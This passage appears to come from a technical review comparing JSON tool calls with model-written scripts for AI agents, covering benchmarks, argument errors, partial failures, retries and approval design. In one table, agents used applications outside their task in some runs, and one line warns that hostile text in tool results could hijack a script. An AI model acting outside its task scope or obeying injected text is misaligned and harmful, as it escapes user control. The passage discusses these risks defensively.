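| Relevant ones only | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| 128 | 81.3% | 78.1% |

JSON lost 2.3 points and code gained 5.5, but JSON was still ahead. With 31 requests, JSON's loss amounts to less than one request per model. Nearly all of code's gain came from the three models with broken line breaks, such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose code score rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. For the other 11 models, code stayed at about 79% and JSON fell from 82.7% to 80.1%.

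Patel and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions helped the weaker models find the right function. Unrelated definitions seem unlikely to do that, and the scripts may have run more often for some other reason. The safest conclusion is that 128 definitions do little harm with either method.

Accuracy fell by 32 points in a third setup, where the model had to search files for the definitions. Anthropic's largest token savings came from loading only the definitions an agent needs, so those savings depend on the agent finding the right ones.

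### Tools that return real results

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested scripts that had to use what the tools returned. The tools belonged to a simulated company with 12 servers for things like billing, chat and calendars, and a program checked whether each task had left the company's data in the right state. Rai chose the main tests and the method of analysis before running the 119 final tasks. The last column gives the results when the stubs showed only that a function returned a dictionary or a list, without describing its contents.

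| Model | JSON | Code | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code did better for all three models, although Gemma's gain is small enough to be chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with JSON. To move Ana's meeting, for example, they would have to guess whether the field with the event's id is called `event_id` or `id`. OpenAI's advice to avoid scripts when the shape of a result is unknown therefore seems sound, at least for weaker models. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and adjusted them on practice tasks, so descriptions on real servers may help less.

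Code also cut token use by 70% to 90%, but this comparison favours code because the JSON agents had all 42 tool definitions in their prompts, while the code agents searched for the ones they needed. In a fairer comparison, a small separate model chose a few tools for both kinds of agent. Qwen solved 98.3% of the tasks with code and 82.4% with JSON, and the other two models improved by 7 and 11 points. Token use still fell by 62% to 72%. The code agents could fall back on JSON if their scripts failed, and Nemotron did so in 13% of its runs.

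All 119 tasks came from just 21 templates, and the models were fairly small and had their reasoning switched off. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 stronger models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting application. In one task, the model must find every unavailable song among the user's favourites before acting on them. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the correct one. The models did the tasks first with JSON tools alone, then with an extra tool that ran Python and could call the others.

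Every model did better with the extra tool, and the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 68.8% to 81.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 42.6% to 62.5%, while Grok 4.5 gained only 3 points. The models were still unreliable, and none solved more than 69% of the tasks on all three attempts.

Zheng and colleagues' figures also give a realistic estimate of how many passes a script saves. Without code, the models made about 60 calls per task in 15 passes, often requesting several at once. With code, they wrote 16 calls in 10 passes. This reduced the number of calls by almost three quarters but the number of passes by only a third.

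However, the tasks probably favour code, because Claude Opus 4.7 had a code tool when it wrote them and the researchers wanted tasks that needed real computation. Most of the published scores with code also correspond to 284 tasks rather than 323, so the two conditions may not cover the same set. The models kept their JSON tools, so the results measure the benefit of having both methods, a combination that OpenAI and Anthropic also offer. On tasks where a model never chose to write code, the option made almost no difference.

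### Filtering and adding up

In *E-Bench*, code helped most with tasks that required filtering by several conditions (10.6 points) and least with those that depended on an exact limit, such as a room's capacity (7.6 points). Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps more with computation than with judgment, but a 3-point difference is modest support.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, found a much clearer difference. They gave 15 models long JSON results from real services, such as hotel bookings and company filings, and asked 1,298 questions about them. The models either answered directly or wrote Python to extract the answer. Code was more accurate for all 15 models when the question required filtering a list or combining several entries, but answering directly was better for 10 of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, when they only had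 to look up one value.

Kate and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's answers question by question, with a schema of the result in the prompt. On questions that combined several entries, switching to code changed 40% of the answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. On simple lookups, it corrected 1% and made 14% wrong. The two main examples of programmatic tool calling fit this pattern. Finding everyone on a team who is over budget requires adding up thousands of expenses, while moving Ana's meeting requires only two values from a short list.

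These models are now old, and newer ones may read long results better. The test also gave code an advantage that it lacks in practice. The models saw the whole result before they wrote the Python, but when one script both calls a tool and processes its result, the model has to write the script before seeing the result. When the researchers supplied only the result's schema, accuracy fell for every model. For instance, a schema might specify that a price is a string but not that every price begins with "USD", so a script that tries to add up the prices will fail.

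### Running out of steps

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple came across another difference while generating training data (*Simulate to Generalize*, 2026). They had GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, carry out tasks in 65 invented applications, while a second copy of the model simulated the applications and made up consistent results. They needed examples in both Python and JSON, so they ran the process once for each. A judge model then rejected runs that had finished with a wrong or poor solution. The table shows how all the runs ended.

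| Outcome | Python (10,509 tasks) | JSON (15,220 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 59.6% | 47.6% |
| Finished, but rejected by the judge | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Reached the limit of 50 steps | 0.01% | 13.5% |
| Simulated application failed | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Agent used an application outside the task | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| Other errors | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Only one Python run reached the limit (0.02% of discarded Python runs), compared with 2,055 JSON runs (25.76% of discarded JSON runs). In this setup, a JSON step could contain only one call, while a Python step could contain a loop that made dozens. Most providers let a model request several JSON calls at once, so an ordinary JSON agent should reach such a limit less often.

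The JSON runs that finished were also wrong more often. The judge rejected 32.1% of them, compared with 21.9% of the finished Python runs. The judge's rejections make up similar shares of all discarded runs, 43% for JSON and 41% for Python, but this comparison is misleading because the JSON runs had many more failures of other kinds. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that over many JSON steps the agent forgets conditions, adds up values wrongly or relies on outdated ones. The two formats also had different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

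Agents that can make several tool calls at once don't always do so. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots either by calling tools or by writing code. The agents that wrote code had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. In 89% of passes with a tool call, the tool-calling agents made only one. This makes sense for a robot because the right movement often depends on the result of the last one. A script can check the result and retry by itself, while a tool-calling agent needs another pass for each retry, and each pass returns three camera images.

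### Agents that can already run code

Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already run scripts from a command line, alongside their other tools. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed every tool except one that ran Python and shell commands. The table shows the change in cost per task compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools.

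| Tasks | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 93 computation tasks | −24.6% | −6.7% (could be chance) |
| 100 repairs to existing software | +14.4% (could be chance) | −19.9% |

Success rates changed by less than 3 points in every case. This is weak evidence about code and JSON in general, because all the agents could already write code, but it shows that the choice of tools can change the cost of a task with little effect on success rates.

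Claude cost more when it repaired software without its editing tool because it had to write a script for every edit. It produced 40% more output tokens, since a JSON call that specifies which text to replace is shorter than a program that does the same thing. Most of the extra cost came from tasks that at least one version of the agent failed. On tasks that every version solved, the difference was only 4.1%. Codex saved money by combining several lookups in one script and by trimming long outputs before reading them. It needed about 18 passes per task either way.

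### A language the model hardly knows

All these comparisons used Python or other languages that models know well, and the usual argument for code depends on that familiarity. *Less Is More* tested CPGQL, a query language for searching the structure of programs, which rarely appears in training data. The test had 20 questions about two Java projects, such as how a user's input reaches a database call. In one version, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a JSON object with fields such as query type and method name, and ordinary software turned this into a query. In a third, the model worked step by step, making JSON calls to five search tools.

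| Model | Query written directly | JSON object turned into a query | JSON calls to search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The JSON object worked best for every model. Nearly all the queries the models wrote themselves ran without an error, but most returned the wrong results, so an application would have had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The two small models' output failed to fit the JSON schema in 35% and 47% of attempts, which limited their gains. Constrained decoding could prevent those failures.

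The study is small, and its models date from 2024. The JSON version also had a large advantage, because the researcher had written the software that built the queries and made sure it covered all 20 tasks. The same models did worst when they had to combine JSON calls on their own, so the format alone doesn't explain the result. A developer who knows in advance what users will ask can do the difficult part once, in ordinary code, and leave the model to fill in a few fields. When nobody has planned for a request, the model has to combine the tools itself, and the studies with real results suggest it does this better in a language it knows well.

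## Which errors and risks remain when the model writes code?

A model that knows JavaScript well can still pass a tool the wrong arguments, and the tool's schema still defines which arguments are valid. In OpenAI's example of programmatic tool calling, a script compares a product's stock with demand. When the script calls `get_inventory` and `get_demand`, the application receives two ordinary tool calls, each with the arguments `{"sku": "sku_123"}` as a JSON string. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when it comes from a script that OpenAI is running.

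The sample application that goes with this advice checks much less. It confirms that the tool exists, parses the JSON and passes the fields to a Python function. An invented `warehouse` parameter would crash the application, because Python rejects arguments that a function doesn't define. But if a tool needed an integer and the script sent `"60"`, Python would accept the string. Constrained decoding can't fully replace the missing check, because it acts on the tokens the model writes, and many of a script's arguments are variables that have no value until the script runs. The developer still needs to validate each call.

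### Invented arguments in ordinary code

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench, a benchmark that measures how often models invent arguments in ordinary code. In each of its 395 tasks, the model must complete a line of JavaScript that sends a request to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets or Slack. The test software intercepts the request before it is sent and compares it with the correct request and the service's specification.

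When the models had to write the whole request, including the web address, GPT-4o got 60% right and the best of 21 open models, Code Llama 70B, got 30%. Among the open models that produced working code, 14% to 39% of the addresses didn't exist. When the researchers supplied the address, GPT-4o got 77% right and Code Llama 70B got 40%, but the service doesn't accept 6% to 31% of the arguments that the open models wrote.

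Without documentation, a model has to rely on its training, which only helps with services that appear often in the training data. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), a small IBM model without documentation wrote valid calls 83% of the time for common cloud functions and 17% of the time for rare ones. A company's private tools may not appear in the training data at all, even if the data includes a lot of JavaScript.

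*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, July 2026) tested two remedies on 24 open models. The first, retrieval, searches the specification and adds the five most relevant entries to the prompt, in a format much like Cloudflare's TypeScript declarations. The right entry was among the five 95% of the time. The second, constrained decoding, used rules generated from the specification. The table shows some of the results for whole requests on the same 395 tasks. A nonexistent operation is a combination of address and request type that the service doesn't offer.

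| Model | Correct, unaided | Correct, retrieval | Correct, constrained decoding | Nonexistent operation, unaided | Nonexistent operation, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 25% | 33% | 46% | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 17% | 24% | 46% | 20% | 3% |
| Code Llama 13B | 18% | 4% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| Code Llama 70B | 30% | 42% | 50% | 27% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 66% | not possible | 15% | 1% |

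Retrieval removed most of the nonexistent operations, but its effect on accuracy was much less consistent. One reason is that models tended to add optional parameters just because the documentation listed them. For example, many used Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes replies easier for people to read. A request with an unnecessary parameter is valid under the schema but doesn't match the correct request.

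Constrained decoding eliminated nonexistent operations and invented arguments. Average accuracy rose from 12% to 32% across the 16 open models that produced working code both with and without the constraints. DeepSeek-Coder 33B did best with both remedies, at 67%, so a third of its requests were still wrong or didn't run. The constraints also can't enforce rules that appear only in a description. For instance, Google Calendar's specification gives the limit of 250 entries per page only in the text, not in the schema.

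Maninger and colleagues also tested models on 28 tasks from real GitHub projects. The open models that produced working code got 47% of these right unaided, probably because the tasks involve common uses of popular services. Constrained decoding raised the average here too, but 6 of 23 models did worse with it.

These rates are probably higher than those for programmatic tool calling today. The models tested are old, and a current system gives the model a typed stub for each tool, so the retrieval column is the closer comparison. As with JSON, documentation and enforcement prevent invented names, but many wrong calls remain.

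### Errors in handling the result

WAPIIBench checks the request but not what the code does with the reply. A script handles replies by rules that the model wrote in advance, and those rules can be wrong.

When a script crashes, the model can use the error message to write a better script, but a failure is harder to detect when the script processes an error message as data. One of Anthropic's sample scripts fetches a server's log, keeps the lines that contain the word "ERROR" and prints how many it found. Suppose the tool fails and returns a message that begins "Error: Query timeout", as in another of Anthropic's examples. Tool results reach the script as strings, so the script could search this message as if it were the log. Because the search is case-sensitive, it would report zero errors. If the model had called the tool directly, it would have seen the timeout message.

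The model can also write a script that assumes the wrong format for a tool's result. In JavaScript, reading a field that doesn't exist returns `undefined` instead of raising an error. If the script for Ana's meeting used `meeting.duration` instead of `meeting.duration_minutes`, the length would be undefined, and converting the arguments to JSON would normally drop the field. A validator would then reject the call for missing a required field. But if the script filtered for events whose `organizer` was Ana, no events would match because the calendar's results have no such field, and the script would report that no meeting exists. Anthropic lists incorrectly parsed results as a common problem and advises developers to document each tool's output format.

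A script can also read the result correctly and choose the wrong item from it. Suppose that the company all-hands is at 9 am on Thursday, so `find_events` returns it before the budget meeting. Ana attends both, and the model has written this script:

```js
const date = "2026-12-10";
const { events } = await tools.find_events({ date, attendee: "Ana" });
const meeting = events[0];

await tools.update_event({
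  event_id: meeting.event_id,
  start: date + "T15:00:00Z",
  duration_minutes: meeting.duration_minutes
});
text("Moved the meeting with Ana to 3 pm.");
```

The script moves the all-hands, which is the wrong meeting. Both calls are schema-valid, the variable passes the id unchanged from the first call to the second, and the calendar returns success. The model reads only the last line of output, a sentence it wrote before it knew what was in the calendar, and tells the user that the meeting has moved.

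With JSON calls, the model would have seen both titles before choosing, and would have seen "Company all-hands" again in the result of the update. It might still have missed the mistake, as models often did in Kraishan's tests. But here the titles never enter the model's context, so it can't notice the mistake.

OpenAI recommends that a script's output include the evidence for its answer. Its stock script returns the available and requested quantities along with the shortage, so the model can check the subtraction. The calendar script could return the title of the event it moved, but the model would see the title only after the move. A safer script stops before the update unless exactly one event matches, as the earlier script for Ana's meeting did.

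Saving scripts for reuse can repeat this kind of mistake. Cloudflare lets an application save a script as a snippet that the model can run again, and advises developers to check that the script completed successfully before saving it. The script above would pass that check, but it would move the wrong meeting again whenever another event came first.

### Scripts that stop halfway

When a script stops partway through, its earlier actions remain in effect. Suppose a script refunds 20 customers for a cancelled concert and crashes on the 13th. Twelve customers have been refunded, but the model may receive only an error message. If it fixes the bug and runs the whole script again, those 12 customers get a second refund. With JSON calls, the model's context would contain the 12 successful results.

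A slow reply can cause the same problem without any bug. When a call times out in Anthropic's runtime, Claude typically retries it. Retrying a database query is harmless, but a payment may already have gone through when the call timed out, so retrying it could pay the customer twice.

OpenAI therefore advises making calls idempotent where possible, so that repeating one has no further effect. Moving Ana's meeting to 3 pm twice leaves it at 3 pm, so that call is idempotent unless `notify` is on, in which case the attendees get two emails. A script can make a refund idempotent by attaching a unique key to it, provided the payment service ignores any request whose key it has already received. The key has to stay the same when the script runs again, so it should come from something fixed, such as the order number and the reason for the refund. If the script generates a random key each time, the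 service will treat the second attempt as a new refund.

OpenAI also suggests telling the model to limit retries and not to repeat completed calls. The model can avoid repeating calls only if it is told which ones were completed, so the script should report its progress. The application also has a record of the calls because it ran them.

Cloudflare keeps such a record automatically. Its runtime numbers each call and marks it as "executing" before it starts and as "applied" once the result is stored. When the script reruns after an approval, it can use the stored results only if it makes the same calls with the same arguments in the same order. A script that uses the current time or a random number may make different calls on the second run, and parallel calls may arrive in a different order. If the calls or their order change, the runtime stops with an error.

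If the server fails after sending a payment but before storing the result, the call stays marked as "executing", and the record can't show whether the payment went through. The record also covers only one run. If the model writes a new script after a crash, that script starts a new run, and the old record doesn't prevent it from paying the same people again.

Cloudflare can also undo calls, in reverse order, if the developer has written a function to reverse each one. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* gives the example of a tool that creates a note, with a function that deletes it. Many actions are harder to reverse. The function receives the call's arguments and result, but for `update_event` both contain only the new time, so the developer would have to store the old time separately. No function can recall an email that people have already read. Cloudflare skips calls that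 it can't reverse and marks a run as "rolled back" if it reversed at least one call, so some changes may remain after a run is marked this way.

### Approving a call inside a program

Asking a user to approve a whole script gives little protection. Most users can't read code, and even a programmer can't tell from `events[0]` which meeting the script will move. The user has to approve each call individually, once its arguments are known.

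In Cloudflare's system, the developer marks which methods require approval, and the application can show the user the pending method and its arguments. For the script above, these would be `update_event`, an id, a time and a length of 45 minutes. The user would probably approve without being able to tell from the id which event would move. The application should look up the title and ask, "Move Company all-hands to 3 pm?" If the user refuses, the run ends, but Cloudflare doesn't undo the script's earlier actions.

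OpenAI says applications should require approval before any high-impact action, whether the model or a script calls the tool. OpenAI's scripts pause whenever they call one of the developer's own functions, so the application can ask the user then. Applications can also do this with Anthropic, but a user who takes more than about four minutes to answer will trigger the timeout, and Claude may then request the same action again.

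Permission to run a script doesn't imply permission to use everything the script might call, so the application should check each call against the user's permissions. It should also check the `caller` field if a tool is meant only for direct calls. Anthropic has a setting for this, but says only that Claude "is guided" to call the tool directly, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

Tool results are also a risk, because they may contain code from a website or a stranger's email. Anthropic warns that a script could be hijacked if it runs this text as code.

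### What the providers advise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare agree on the easy cases but differ on searching and on actions that change data.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, or a few small calls | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Many results to filter, combine or add up | Code | Code | Code |
| Dependent calls where code can work out the next argument | Code, with explicit limits and failure behaviour | Code, but little gain for one or two calls | Code |
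| Each result needs fresh judgment | Direct | Direct | No specific advice |
| Open-ended search | Direct if each result should affect the next step | Code | No specific advice |
| Writes and approvals | Direct by default | Direct if the user must respond between calls | Either, with approval set for each method |

Only Anthropic's guide supports its advice with measurements. The 38% token saving mentioned earlier came from an internal benchmark with 75 project-management tools, and accuracy didn't change. The 8% rise in cost came from τ²-Bench, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, and scores didn't change either. On BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two benchmarks of multi-step web research, scripts improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens.

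The research result seems to contradict OpenAI's advice on search, but the two companies may have different tasks in mind. A script can filter 50 search results by date without judgment, but deciding what to search for next often requires reading them. Anthropic doesn't name the model behind its internal figures or publish the project-management benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat that test. Work by Kate and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues also independently supports Anthropic's advice to use code for filtering and adding up.

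The OpenAI and Cloudflare guides give no figures. OpenAI tells developers to start with direct calls, then compare both methods on their own tasks, including how each recovers from errors and whether it causes unwanted side effects. None of the three guides reports how often scripts repeat a payment or change the wrong record, so the advice on writes and approvals is based only on reasoning.

The reasoning is sound, though, and a developer can follow it and still use scripts. For the cancelled concert, a script could read the ticket sales, remove duplicates and return a list of what each customer is owed, without paying anyone. The model and a member of staff could then check the list, and the application could issue the refunds through direct calls, each with its own key.
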